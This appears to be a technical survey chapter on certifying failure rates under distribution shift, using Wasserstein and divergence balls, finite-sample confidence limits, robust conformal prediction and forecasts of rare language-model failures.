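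The test failure rate barely affects this result. If the inputs stopped just short of 4, so that the system never failed in testing, the worst case would still be about 0.8%, whereas a KL ball of any finite radius would give zero. If every passing input lay at least 10 away from the failure set, a radius of 0.01 could add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate.

### An insurer's probability of ruin

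Blanchet and Murthy's example is an insurer that starts with some capital, collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims at random times. It fails if its reserves reach zero before time 100. The exact probability of failure is hard to compute, so a common shortcut replaces the claims with Brownian motion, a continuous random path with the same mean and variance. An "input" is an entire history of reserves. The distance between two histories is roughly the largest gap between them at any time, so a history's distance from failure is the lowest level its reserves reach. The worst-case probability of failure is given by the Brownian motion formula with less starting capital.

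They simulated heavy-tailed claims, where the chance of a claim larger than $x$ is $x^{-2.2}$, and set premiums 10% above expected claims. To estimate the radius, they built paired claims histories and Brownian paths from the same simulated claims. Any such pairing is a transport plan, so its transport cost is an upper limit on the distance. For comparison, they used an approximation to the true ruin probability that becomes exact as capital grows. The table gives their worst-case bounds and the other two estimates, which are calculated from the ratios they report.

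| Initial capital | Brownian estimate | Worst-case bound | Large-capital approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.2% | 22.9% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 4.9% | 0.40% |
| 150 | $4\times10^{-7}$ | 1.8% | 0.17% |
| 200 | $5\times10^{-11}$ | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| 250 | $7\times10^{-16}$ | 0.65% | 0.06% |

At a capital of 250, the Brownian estimate is too low by a factor of about a trillion, because Brownian motion has no sudden large claims. The worst-case bound is too high by a factor of 11 in that row and by 11 to 15 in the others. An insurer could still act on a bound this loose. Keeping the probability of ruin near 1% requires capital of about 70 under the Brownian model and about 200 under the bound, and Blanchet and Murthy note that insurers facing an uncertain model often multiply their premiums or capital by three or four anyway.

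### The one-variable dual

The worst case is also the solution of a minimization over a single number:

$$R(\rho) = \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_P\big[(1-\lambda\, d(X,A))^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative values with 0. It is easy to see why the right side is never too low. Suppose a transport plan within the budget moves each input $X$ to some $Y$. The average of $d(X,Y)$ is at most $\rho$, so for any $\lambda$

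$$Q(A) \le \lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Y\in A\} - \lambda\, d(X,Y)\big].$$

The bracket is at most $1-\lambda\,d(X,A)$ if $Y$ fails and at most 0 otherwise, so every $\lambda$ gives a valid upper bound. Blanchet and Murthy proved the harder part, that the best $\lambda$ gives the exact worst case. Gao and Kleywegt independently proved a similar theorem.

The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a penalty per unit of probability and distance moved. Moving a unit of probability from $x$ into $A$ raises the failure rate by 1 and incurs a penalty of $\lambda\,d(x,A)$, so the move gives a net gain whenever $d(x,A) < 1/\lambda$. The threshold distance $u^*$ is $1/\lambda^*$, where $\lambda^*$ is the optimal value of $\lambda$. In the normal example $\lambda^*$ is $1/1.59$, or 0.63, so increasing the radius by another 0.001 would raise the worst-case failure rate by about 0.06 percentage points.

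Conversely, the radius at which the worst-case failure rate reaches $\alpha$ equals $\alpha$ times the average distance to failure among the share $\alpha$ of inputs nearest to failure. For the normal inputs, the nearest 1% lie 1.34 from failure on average, so a radius of 0.0134 gives a worst-case failure rate of 1%. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) uses this relation to describe the best classifier for a given radius as the one that maximizes the average distance to misclassification among the inputs nearest to it.

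For a severity score $\ell$ in place of a yes/no failure, the expectation becomes $\mathbb{E}_P[\sup_y\{\ell(y)-\lambda\,d(X,y)\}]$. Unlike a yes/no failure, an unbounded score can keep growing as inputs move farther, so the adversary may approach the worst case without reaching it. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) gives an example in which every input is 0 and the score at $y$ is $\max\{y-1,0\}$. The adversary can move a share $1/k$ of the probability to $k\rho$, and as $k$ grows the expected score approaches $\rho$ but never reaches it. If the score grows faster than the transport cost, the worst case is infinite.

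### When probability sits on single points

The enlarged-set formula assumes that the adversary can use its budget exactly. If the reference distribution puts positive probability on individual inputs, $h$ rises in jumps, and this may be impossible without splitting an input's probability. Suppose the distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely inputs. One already fails, the next four lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from failure, and the rest are further away. A radius of 0.008 corresponds to a total distance of 8 over the 1,000 inputs. Moving the three nearest passing inputs uses 6. The remaining 2 is enough to move half the probability of the input at distance 4, so the worst-case failure rate is $(1+3+0.5)/1000$, or 0.45%.

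Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, give the general rule for $N$ equally likely points. With the points sorted by distance to failure, let $j$ be the number that the budget covers completely, including those that already fail, and let $q$ be the fraction of the next point that the remaining budget covers. The worst-case failure rate is $(j+q)/N$. In the example, the enlarged-set formula would give 0.4% or 0.5%, depending on whether it included the input at distance 4.

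When all different inputs are distance 1 apart, every passing input is equally far from failure, and the same rule gives the total variation result, $p+\rho$.

### A simpler bound

For any distance $u>0$,

$$R(\rho) \le P\big(d(X,A)\le u\big) + \frac{\rho}{u}.$$

The proof uses a transport plan that moves $X$ to $Y$ at an average distance of at most $\rho$. If $Y$ fails, either $X$ was within $u$ of the failure set or $X$ moved further than $u$. By Markov's inequality, the second event has probability at most $\rho/u$.

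The bound holds for every $u$, so one can choose the value that makes it smallest. For the normal inputs, that value is about 1.17 and gives a bound of 1.09%, compared with the exact worst-case rate of 0.79%. Poor choices give looser bounds, such as 2.0% at $u=0.5$ and 2.8% at $u=2$. The bound's advantage is that it requires only the share of inputs within distance $u$ of failure, not the distance of each input.

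For models fitted by convex optimization, Campi, Caré and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, combine this inequality with a statistical bound on its first term. Trying several values of $u$ on the same data adds chances of error and so requires a correction, which they find is small.

Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, apply that result to control systems. A reachable set is a region that should contain a system's state at a given future step. They fit one region per step to recorded trajectories and count a new trajectory as a failure if it leaves its region at any step. In simulation, they fitted regions of three shapes to 1,000 trajectories and repeated the experiment five times. They drew 3,000 test trajectories from a slightly different distribution,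 with about 5% more spread and small changes in the means. A Wasserstein radius of 0.0243 was enough to cover this shift. The observed failure rate stayed below the bound for all three shapes.

The shift was mild, however, and the term $\rho/u$ can easily dominate. At that radius, the term is 2.4% if the regions can tolerate movements of $u = 1$, but 24% if they can tolerate only $u = 0.1$. Pantazis and Chong warn that the term can grow significantly for much larger shifts unless the user adjusts $u$.

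### When every input may move by a fixed amount

As the order $r$ grows without limit, the Wasserstein distance becomes the infinity-Wasserstein distance $W_\infty$, which is at most $\varepsilon$ when some transport plan moves no input further than $\varepsilon$. The adversary no longer has a shared budget. It may move every input by up to $\varepsilon$, and it can't save on one input to spend more on another. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) proves that the worst-case failure rate is then

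$$\sup\{Q(A) : W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon\} = P\big(\text{some failing input lies within } \varepsilon \text{ of } X\big).$$

This is the usual measure of adversarial robustness in machine learning, in which an attacker sees each input and may alter it slightly. Kuhn and colleagues show that, for general losses, the worst expected loss over the ball equals the average, over reference inputs, of the highest loss within $\varepsilon$ of each input. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed inputs, minimizes the same quantity.

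A Wasserstein ball of finite order contains the infinity-Wasserstein ball of the same radius, so its worst-case failure rate is at least as high, as *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) also shows. The difference is large for the normal inputs.

| Distance, with radius 0.01 | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|
| $W_1$ | 0.79% |
| $W_2$ | 0.044% |
| $W_\infty$ | 0.0033% |

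If every input drifts upwards by 0.01, the failure rate rises only from 3.2 to 3.3 in 100,000. An adversary that uses the same total movement on just the inputs nearest to failure makes the failure rate 240 times as high as the uniform drift does. An adversary with a fixed limit on how far it can move each input would need a limit of 1.59 to match that.

Tests against per-input adversaries of different strengths therefore provide everything that the $W_1$ bound requires. Write $G(s)$ for the failure rate when each input may move by up to $s$. The dual then becomes

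$$R(\rho) = \min_{u>0}\Big\{\frac{\rho}{u} + \frac1u\int_0^u G(s)\,ds\Big\},$$

which is $\rho/u$ plus the average of $G$ between 0 and $u$. The simpler bound replaces that average with its largest value, $G(u)$.

A fixed movement can also represent ordinary variation. Campi and colleagues fitted a band that predicts lift, using 1,350 measurements from 12 flights of a remotely piloted scale aircraft that NASA flew into stalls. They then let each measurement move anywhere within an ellipsoid that typically covers the differences between flights. With 99.99% confidence, between 4.8% and 12.0% of measurements could leave the band this way. On four other flights, 1.9% of measurements fell outside it. A band 18% wider, fitted to perturbed measurements as well as the originals, lowered the upper limit to 2.9% and the observed rate to 0.3%. The upper limits were six to nine times the observed rates,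 as expected, since a new flight doesn't shift every measurement in its most damaging direction.

Using this measure on correctly labeled inputs normally means assuming that a small movement leaves the label unchanged. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* points out that even a perfect classifier can then have a positive failure rate. If examples of two classes are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the adversary can move them to the same point, where no classifier can label both correctly.

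### Finding the distance to failure

All these formulas take $d(x,A)$ as known. For some systems it is a short calculation. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn treat a system that is safe while several linear limits $a_k\cdot x < b_k$ all hold, so that the safe region is a polytope, a shape with flat faces. If inputs can take any value, the distance from a safe input to failure is the distance to the nearest face,

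$$d(x,A) = \min_k \frac{b_k - a_k\cdot x}{\lVert a_k\rVert_*},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures movement (for Euclidean distance, the two are the same). With limits $x_1<10$ and $x_1+x_2<12$, for example, the input $(6,3)$ is 4 from the first face and $3/\sqrt2$, or 2.1, from the second, so its distance to failure is 2.1. Putting these distances into the dual gives the worst case for a set of sample points. Their full formula also allows for linear limits on which inputs are possible, and it is a linear program if the norm adds up the changes in the coordinates or takes the largest. Designing a system to meet a limit on the worst case is harder than evaluating a finished one. Chen and colleagues need a mixed-integer program, which combines continuous quantities with yes/no choices about individual data points.

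A neural network's failure set has no such simple description, so the usual approach is to search for failures, for example by following the network's gradients from $x$ until its answer becomes wrong. If the search finds a failing input $y$, then $d(x,A)$ is at most $d(x,y)$, but a closer failure may exist. Searches can therefore overstate the distance to failure, which makes the calculated worst case too low. If a search overstated every distance in the normal example by half, the calculation would give 0.58% when the true worst case is 0.79%. The 0.58% is still a valid lower bound, because moving inputs to the failures found produces a distribution in the ball with that failure rate. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) develops attacks for Wasserstein balls, which limit the shift of the distribution as a whole rather than of each input separately.

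A valid certificate requires a proof that no failing input lies within some distance $m(x)$ of $x$. The true distance is then at least $m(x)$, so replacing it with $m(x)$ in the dual can only raise the bound. If the proofs covered half of each true distance in the normal example, the certificate would be 1.4%, nearly twice the exact value. Together with the search, it would place the worst case between 0.58% and 1.4%.

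Such proofs can come from a limit on how fast the network's output changes (a Lipschitz constant), or from a verifier that checks every input in a region at once. If the proof fails for an input, we must count that input as at distance 0 from failure. Suppose a verifier shows that 99% of inputs from the reference distribution have no failure within distance 0.5. At a radius of 0.01, the simpler bound gives $1\% + 0.01/0.5$, or 3%. In practice, the verifier can be run on only a finite sample from the reference distribution, which adds statistical error. For a chatbot, someone must also first define a distance between texts.

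## From a finite test sample to a valid bound

The formulas so far assume that the reference distribution $P$ is known, but a tester has only a sample from it. A certificate therefore has to allow for both the error in estimating the failure rate $p$ under $P$ and the difference between $P$ and the deployment distribution. More testing reduces the first but not the second.

### Confidence limits for yes/no failures

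The simplest valid method accounts for sampling error first and then for the shift. The tester computes an upper confidence limit $\bar p$ for the failure rate, then uses it in place of $p$ in the formula for the ball. Duchi and Namkoong note that the worst-case failure rate in an f-divergence ball never decreases as $p$ rises. The true worst case is therefore at most the calculated one if $p \le \bar p$, which holds with at least 95% confidence. The same $\bar p$ works for every divergence and radius, because a calculated bound can be too low only if $p$ exceeds $\bar p$. The tests must be independent draws from $P$, and the developer can't count tests again after using them to improve the system.

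Suppose a system passes all 10,000 of its tests. If its failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which falls to 5% at $p = 0.0003$, so 0.0003 is the 95% upper limit on $p$. For a KL ball of radius 0.1, $q = 0.028$ solves the equation, so the certificate is 2.8%. The failures contribute $0.028 \ln(0.028/0.0003) \approx 0.127$ and everything else contributes $0.972 \ln(0.972/0.9997) \approx -0.027$, for a total of 0.100. With a single failure in the 10,000 tests, the limit on $p$ would be 0.00047 and the certificate 3.1%.

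Certifying 1% at the same radius requires a limit on $p$ of about $1.68 \times 10^{-7}$. Reaching that limit takes about 18 million tests without a failure, from $\ln 20 / (1.68 \times 10^{-7})$.

| Distance, with radius 0.1 | Certificate after 10,000 tests without a failure | Failure-free tests needed to certify 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 10.0% | impossible |
| KL | 2.8% | 18 million |
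| Hellinger | 2.5% | impossible |
| Chi-square | 0.58% | 3,600 |
| Ratio at most 10 | 0.30% | 3,000 |

Using the observed failure rate of zero instead of its upper limit would give certificates of 0% for KL, chi-square and the ratio cap. The difference matters much less when a test produces many failures. For the chatbot with 100 failures in 100,000 prompts, the one-sided limit is 0.00118 and the KL certificate is 3.9%. The certificate would be 3.7% if $p$ were known to be exactly 0.001.

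The bound also depends on the choice of confidence limit. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers the equivalent problem of setting a threshold that at most 0.1% of future scores will exceed. At 95% confidence, an exact binomial calculation needs 2,995 samples, while Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose bound, needs 1,499,866. After 10,000 tests without a failure, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 1.2% on $p$, which raises the KL certificate from 2.8% to 8.8%.

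### Severity scores

For a loss that measures severity, the usual estimate of the worst case is the plug-in estimator, which gives each of the $n$ observations probability $1/n$ and calculates the worst case as if this sample were $P$. For the chi-square ball, Duchi and Namkoong reduce the dual to a minimization over one number. With chi-square scaled as in the earlier tables, the estimate is

$$\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \sqrt{1+\rho}\,\Big(\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n (\ell_i-\eta)_+^2\Big)^{1/2}\right\}.$$

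Only losses above $\eta$ enter the sum, so at a large radius the estimate can depend on just a few observations.

The plug-in estimate is too low on average, so a certificate needs an allowance for this error. For any fixed $\eta$, the square root of a sample average is on average no higher than the true value. Choosing the $\eta$ that gives the smallest result on the sample lowers the estimate further.

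Duchi and Namkoong derive such an allowance for bounded losses, but its constants are too large for practical use. For losses between 0 and 1, a chi-square radius of 0.1 and 10,000 observations, the formula gives a margin of error of about 12. They also derive large-sample confidence intervals for the parameters of a model trained to minimize the worst-case loss, but not for the worst-case loss itself.

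Splitting the sample gives a more usable limit. Every choice of $\lambda$ and $\eta$ in the dual gives a valid bound, so the tester can choose them using one half of the data and then hold them fixed. The only unknown left in the bound is the average of a transformed loss, and standard methods give an upper confidence limit for it from the other half. For KL, the transformed loss is $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. When $\lambda$ is small, a few severe failures can dominate its average and make the limit very loose.

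### Why heavy reweighting needs so much data

Some of this error is unavoidable. Duchi and Namkoong prove lower bounds on the error of any method that estimates the worst case from $n$ observations. The difficulty appears even when failures are yes/no. A system with a failure rate of $1/n$ has about a 37% chance of passing all $n$ tests, so passing them all doesn't reliably distinguish it from a perfect system. Yet for $n = 10{,}000$, the two systems' worst-case failure rates differ by 0.1 percentage points if the ratio is capped at 10, by 0.33 points in a chi-square ball of radius 0.1, and by 2.3 points in a KL ball of that radius.

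The size of this gap depends on how fast $f(t)$ grows. If it grows like $t^k$, raising the probability of failure from $1/n$ to $q$ adds roughly $\frac1n (qn)^k$ to the divergence. Setting this equal to $\rho$ gives

$$q \approx \rho^{1/k}\, n^{-(k-1)/k}.$$

For $k$ between 1 and 2, this matches the rate in Duchi and Namkoong's lower bound. For $k$ above 2, it is smaller than the ordinary $1/\sqrt n$ error of an average, so that error sets the rate. They also show that the plug-in estimator achieves these rates up to logarithmic factors, so no other method can do much better as the sample grows.

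| Growth of $f(t)$ | Error shrinks as | Data needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| $t^2$ (chi-square) or faster | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times as much |
| $t^{1.5}$ | $n^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times |
| $t^{1.25}$ | $n^{-1/5}$ | 100,000 times |
| $t^{1.1}$ | $n^{-1/11}$ | 100 billion times |

KL corresponds to $t \ln t$, which grows more slowly than any power above 1, so its guaranteed error shrinks more slowly than any power of $n$. When the function grows this slowly, the adversary can put substantial probability on failures too rare to appear in the sample. The total variation ball that allows new inputs does not have this problem because its worst case is always $p + \rho$, which is as easy to estimate as $p$.

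These convergence rates apply to the failure rate that makes estimation hardest at each sample size. For a fixed failure rate above zero, the error of the KL estimate eventually shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ too, which is why the bound for the chatbot with 100 recorded failures needed so little allowance for sampling error.

### Balls that account for sampling error

A ball around the sample can also give a confidence interval for the average loss under $P$ when there is no shift. Duchi and Namkoong attribute this result to earlier work by Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong and by Lam and Zhou, who connected such balls to empirical likelihood, a method that builds confidence intervals by slightly reweighting the observations. The radius must shrink in proportion to $1/n$. In a chi-square ball of radius $2.71/n$ (0.00027 for 10,000 observations), the highest average loss is normally the sample mean plus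 $1.645/\sqrt n$ standard deviations, which is the usual one-sided 95% limit.

This interval is only approximate, and it breaks down for rare failures. If no test failed, every reweighting of the sample has a failure rate of zero. *Ordered Risk Minimization* (Coppens and Patrinos, 2023) solves this by adding one artificial observation with the largest possible loss. It then chooses the radius so that, for any sample size, the worst-case average loss is at least the true average loss with the desired confidence.

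To find this radius, they sort the losses and consider the probability that a new loss falls in each gap between neighbours. These probabilities depend on the sample, but for continuous losses they are uniformly distributed over all the ways of dividing 1 into $n$ parts, whatever the distribution of the losses. The radius can therefore be found once by simulation and tabulated. Coppens and Patrinos show that the method is also valid for losses that are not continuous, such as yes/no failures. The method requires a loss fixed independently of the sample, and its radius covers only sampling error.

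Neither method needs the ball to contain $P$. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that a KL ball around a sample contains a continuous $P$ with probability zero, because $P$ gives the sampled points no probability. A Wasserstein ball can contain both the sample and a continuous $P$. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use results on how samples concentrate around their source to choose a radius for which the ball contains $P$ with confidence $1-\beta$. When it does, the worst-case expected loss over the ball is an upper limit on the true expected loss, even for a decision chosen after seeing the data.

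The necessary radius can be very large when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose inputs are uniform on a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the ground metric is the largest difference in any coordinate. The points within 0.185 of a given input fill at most $0.37^{10}$ of the cube, or about 1 part in 21,000. A sample of 10,000 inputs therefore leaves more than half the cube further than 0.185 from every sampled point. Any transport plan from the sample to $P$ must move more than half the probability at least that far, so $W_1$ is above 0.09. Halving the distance of 0.185 in this argument would take $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many inputs in ten dimensions and $2^{100}$ times as many in a hundred.

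### Avoiding the dependence on dimension

Long and colleagues report that Gao later proved guarantees without this dependence on dimension for broad classes of learning problems. For a fixed failure set, we can avoid the dependence directly, because the worst case depends on $P$ only through one number per input, its distance to failure.

Let $G(s)$ again be the probability that an input lies within $s$ of failure, and let $\hat G(s)$ be the corresponding share of the sample. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with 95% confidence,

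$$G(s) \le \hat G(s) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}} \quad \text{for every } s \text{ at once}.$$

The worst-case failure rate is the minimum over $u$ of $\rho/u$ plus the average of $G$ between 0 and $u$. Replacing $G$ with its upper limit raises this minimum by exactly the square-root term, so the certificate is the worst case calculated from the sample plus that term, for all radii and any number of dimensions. With 10,000 tests, the term is 1.2 percentage points. In the example with normal inputs, where the true worst case is about 0.8%, a typical certificate would be about 2.0%.

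A tester who fixes one distance $u$ in advance can use the exact binomial limit instead, which is tighter when few inputs lie near failure. Suppose a verifier proves that 9,900 of 10,000 sampled inputs have no failure within distance 0.5. The 95% upper limit on the unverified share of $P$ is then 1.18%. At a radius of 0.01, adding $0.01/0.5$ gives a certified failure rate of at most 3.2%, compared with 3% when the verified share was known exactly. High input dimension may make verification harder, but it doesn't increase the sampling error.

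### One radius for two purposes

Duchi and Namkoong distinguish a radius that shrinks as $1/n$, which accounts for sampling error, from a fixed radius, which accounts for shift. The same software can compute the worst case for both, so a report needs to state which of the two its radius covers. A chi-square radius of $2.71/n$ is 0.00027 after 10,000 tests and 0.0000027 after a million. If a developer presented the resulting bound as protection against shift, it would cover smaller shifts as testing continued, even though the deployment had not become more predictable.

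A fixed radius around the sample can fail in the opposite way, by giving a bound that is too low. With 10,000 tests, no failures and a chi-square radius of 0.1, the worst-case failure rate in the ball around the sample is zero, while the valid certificate is 0.58%.

For Wasserstein distance, one ball can cover both uncertainties if its radius is their sum. With $\hat P$ for the sample, the triangle inequality gives

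$$W_1(\hat P, Q) \le W_1(\hat P, P) + W_1(P, Q).$$

In the ten-dimensional example, a total radius of 0.1 would leave less than 0.01 for shift, since sampling error takes up more than 0.09. KL and chi-square divergences don't satisfy the triangle inequality, so their radii can't simply be added. Putting a confidence limit through the formula avoids the issue, because sampling error affects only $\bar p$ and the whole radius is available for shift.

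Long and colleagues say that analysts usually tune a Wasserstein radius on validation data or treat it as a design choice, because the theoretical value depends on constants they rarely know. The bound then holds for every distribution in the chosen ball, but it comes with no stated confidence that the ball contains $P$, let alone the deployment distribution.

### Prediction sets that keep their coverage

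In conformal prediction, a failure is a prediction set that omits the correct answer. The procedure scores each candidate answer, with higher scores for answers that fit the input worse, and keeps every answer whose score is at or below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the failure rate but makes the sets larger. To protect against a shift, the designer inverts the ball's formula to find the failure rate required under $P$, then sets the threshold to achieve it.

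To keep the failure rate at or below 10% throughout a chi-square ball of radius 0.1, the rate under $P$ must be at most 3.9%. With 1,000 calibration scores, the threshold is then the 962nd smallest, compared with about the 900th if there were no shift. Cauchois and colleagues prove that the finite sample has little effect on average coverage, which here is at least 89.98%. A small correction restores the full 90%. Their theorem also limits the loss of coverage when the true shift is larger than the assumed one. If the chi-square divergence were 0.3, average coverage would still be at least 85.5%. They require $f(t)/t$ to grow without limit, so the guarantee does not cover inputs that never occur under $P$.

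Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow such inputs. In their model every input may move by up to $\varepsilon$, and a share $\delta$ of the probability may move anywhere. This combines an infinity-Wasserstein ball with a total variation ball. If $\varepsilon$ measures the movement of scores, the worst-case failure rate at threshold $t$ is

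$$P(\text{score} > t - \varepsilon) + \delta.$$

To keep the failure rate at or below $\alpha$, the designer adds $\varepsilon$ to the $1-\alpha+\delta$ quantile of the reference scores and uses the result as the threshold. If $\delta$ is at least $\alpha$, the guarantee is vacuous, because the adversary can cause too many failures at any threshold.

The simpler Wasserstein bound from the previous section has the same form, because a shift with $W_1 \le \rho$ satisfies the Lévy–Prokhorov condition with $\varepsilon = u$ and $\delta = \rho/u$. Aolaritei and colleagues need a Lipschitz constant for the scoring function to convert input movements into score movements. If this constant is 50, an input movement of 0.01 can change the score by 0.5, which would make the result useless for scores between 0 and 1.

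These coverage guarantees hold on average over possible calibration samples, but a developer has only one sample. Long and colleagues tested how much this matters without distribution shift, using an image classifier and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. In each of 1,000 random splits, they used 1,000 images for calibration and measured coverage on the other 49,000. Standard conformal prediction averaged 90.1% coverage, but it reached the 90% target in only 54.7% of the splits. An exact binomial correction designed to reach the target in 90% of splits did so in 90.4%, and increased the average prediction set only from 1.8 labels to 2.0.

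They compared this correction with a Wasserstein method that adds a fixed amount to the threshold. The conformal correction raises the threshold's probability level, so how far the threshold moves depends on how densely the scores are packed near it. A Wasserstein radius that provably covers sampling error must allow for the lowest density anywhere in the range of scores, and with the formula that Long and colleagues use, its eventual effect on the threshold is always larger than that of the conformal correction. On ImageNet they used hand-picked radii. Adding 0.03 met the target in 96.5% of splits, but in 6% of splits it pushed the threshold above the highest possible score, so every prediction set contained all 1,000 labels.

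Under a Lévy–Prokhorov shift, Long and colleagues combine the two corrections but keep sampling error and shift separate. For $n$ calibration scores and confidence $1-\beta$, their threshold is the sample quantile at level

$$1 - \alpha + \delta + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}},$$

plus $\varepsilon$. With 1,000 scores, 90% coverage, 90% confidence and $\delta = 0.02$, the level is about 95.4%, of which 3.4 points are for sampling error and 2 are for shift. Collecting more data reduces only the 3.4.

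Long and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and fog to photographs at five levels of severity. They calibrated on clean images and tested on corrupted ones, with $\delta = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 0.002$. Standard conformal prediction fell further below 90% coverage as the corruption increased. The corrected threshold kept its guarantee at low severity but gradually lost it as severity rose. A version that used a Wasserstein radius for sampling error maintained coverage at higher severities than the others, partly by returning sets that contained every label. Long and colleagues had chosen $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ so that the method of Aolaritei and colleagues would reach 90% average coverage at the mildest severity. The results therefore show how coverage declines as a shift grows beyond a budget fitted to mild corruption, but they don't test whether someone could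 have chosen that budget before seeing corrupted images.

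## Very rare failures: why a small shift can matter so much

The bounds so far limit the share of inputs on which a system fails. When a failure is so serious that one occurrence is too many, the expected number of failures matters more, and it grows with the number of prompts. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1 prompt in a trillion and receives a billion prompts. Without a shift, we expect 0.001 failures. In a KL ball of radius 0.001, the worst-case failure rate is about 0.006%, which is low by most standards but means about 59,000 expected failures.

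No developer can confirm a failure rate of 1 in a trillion by counting failures. Forecasts of very rare failures therefore extrapolate from near misses and depend on the far tail of the distribution, where a small shift can have its largest effect.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability $\pi$ that a model responds to each test prompt with some harmful behaviour, then converts it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln \pi)$. An increase of 3.4 in this score takes a prompt from a one-in-a-billion chance of harmful behaviour to an even chance.

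Their method assumes that the highest scores have an exponential tail, so the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. The method fits this line to the ten highest test scores and extends it to the one-in-$N$ score, which one prompt in $N$ exceeds. That score is the forecast for the worst prompt in a deployment of $N$ prompts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They drew both sets of prompts from the same distribution and left distribution shift to later work.

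### A tiny shift with a large effect on the worst score

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the worst score can rise even when the KL or Wasserstein distance is small. Their Proposition 5 applies to any distance $\kappa > 0$, however small, and any increase $D$, however large. For every $N$ that is sufficiently large given $\kappa$ and $D$, there are two score distributions within $\kappa$ of each other, in both KL divergence and $W_1$, whose one-in-$N$ scores differ by at least $D$.

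In this construction, the reference scores are exponential, so a share $e^{-x}$ of them exceeds $x$ and the one-in-$N$ score is $\ln N$. Deployment scores are drawn the same way, but each has probability $2/N$ of being increased by $c = \ln N + D$. A share of at least $2/N$ of deployment scores then exceeds $c$, so the one-in-$N$ score rises by at least $D$.

Both distances stay small because so little probability is involved. A share $2/N$ moves by $c$, which costs at most $2c/N$ in $W_1$. For KL, the ratio of new to old probability is just below 1 for scores under $c$ and at most $1+2e^D$ above it, where the deployment distribution places at most $3/N$ of its probability. Hence

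$$\mathrm{KL} \le \frac{3}{N}\ln(1+2e^D), \qquad W_1 \le \frac{2(\ln N + D)}{N}.$$

For a million prompts and $D = 10$, the one-in-a-million score rises from 13.8 to at least 23.8, while the KL divergence is at most 0.000032 and the $W_1$ distance is at most 0.000048. Even a test of 1,000 prompts drawn from the deployment distribution would include no prompts from the rare component 99.8% of the time.

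This is consistent with the earlier formulas for divergence balls, because the construction uses the same two-valued reweighting as their worst case. If scores above $c$ count as failures, the failure rate rises from about 5 in 100 billion to 2 in a million. A bound on the rate remains valid and low, but a million prompts now contain two failures on average.

Schwarzer and Niekum note that the result does not rule out a very conservative forecast, and that it does not show that every forecast fails at a fixed deployment size. The order of the choices matters, because $N$ comes last. If $N$ is fixed, a small enough ball does limit the worst score. For exponential reference scores, the largest possible increase $D$ in the one-in-$N$ score within a $W_1$ ball of radius $\rho$ solves

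$$D - 1 + e^{-D} = \rho N.$$

The left side, divided by $N$, is the transport cost of moving the top $1/N$ of the scores up to $\ln N + D$. The same equation holds to a close approximation for a KL ball. With a million prompts, a radius of $10^{-8}$ allows an increase of 0.14, a radius of $10^{-6}$ allows 1.8, and a radius of $10^{-4}$ allows 101. The radius would have to shrink in proportion to $1/N$ to give the same protection as $N$ grows. Few developers could justify a radius as small as one in a million.

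### The tail index

Many quantities, such as insurance claims, have heavier tails than the exponential. The probability of a value above $x$ then falls roughly like $x^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. Values ten times as large are 100 times as rare when the index is 2, but only ten times as rare when it is 1.

An error in the index matters more the further one extrapolates. If the true index is 2 and an analyst uses 2.5, the estimated probability of a value above 1,000 is about 32 times too low. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart, 2026) therefore studies estimators that rarely overestimate the index. It also shows that no useful estimator can offer this protection uniformly over all heavy-tailed distributions. Any sample is compatible with a tail that becomes much heavier just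 beyond the largest observation, so a uniformly safe estimate must approach zero as the sample grows, whatever the data. An estimate near zero is uninformative because it implies that the probability of exceeding a high threshold hardly falls as the threshold rises.

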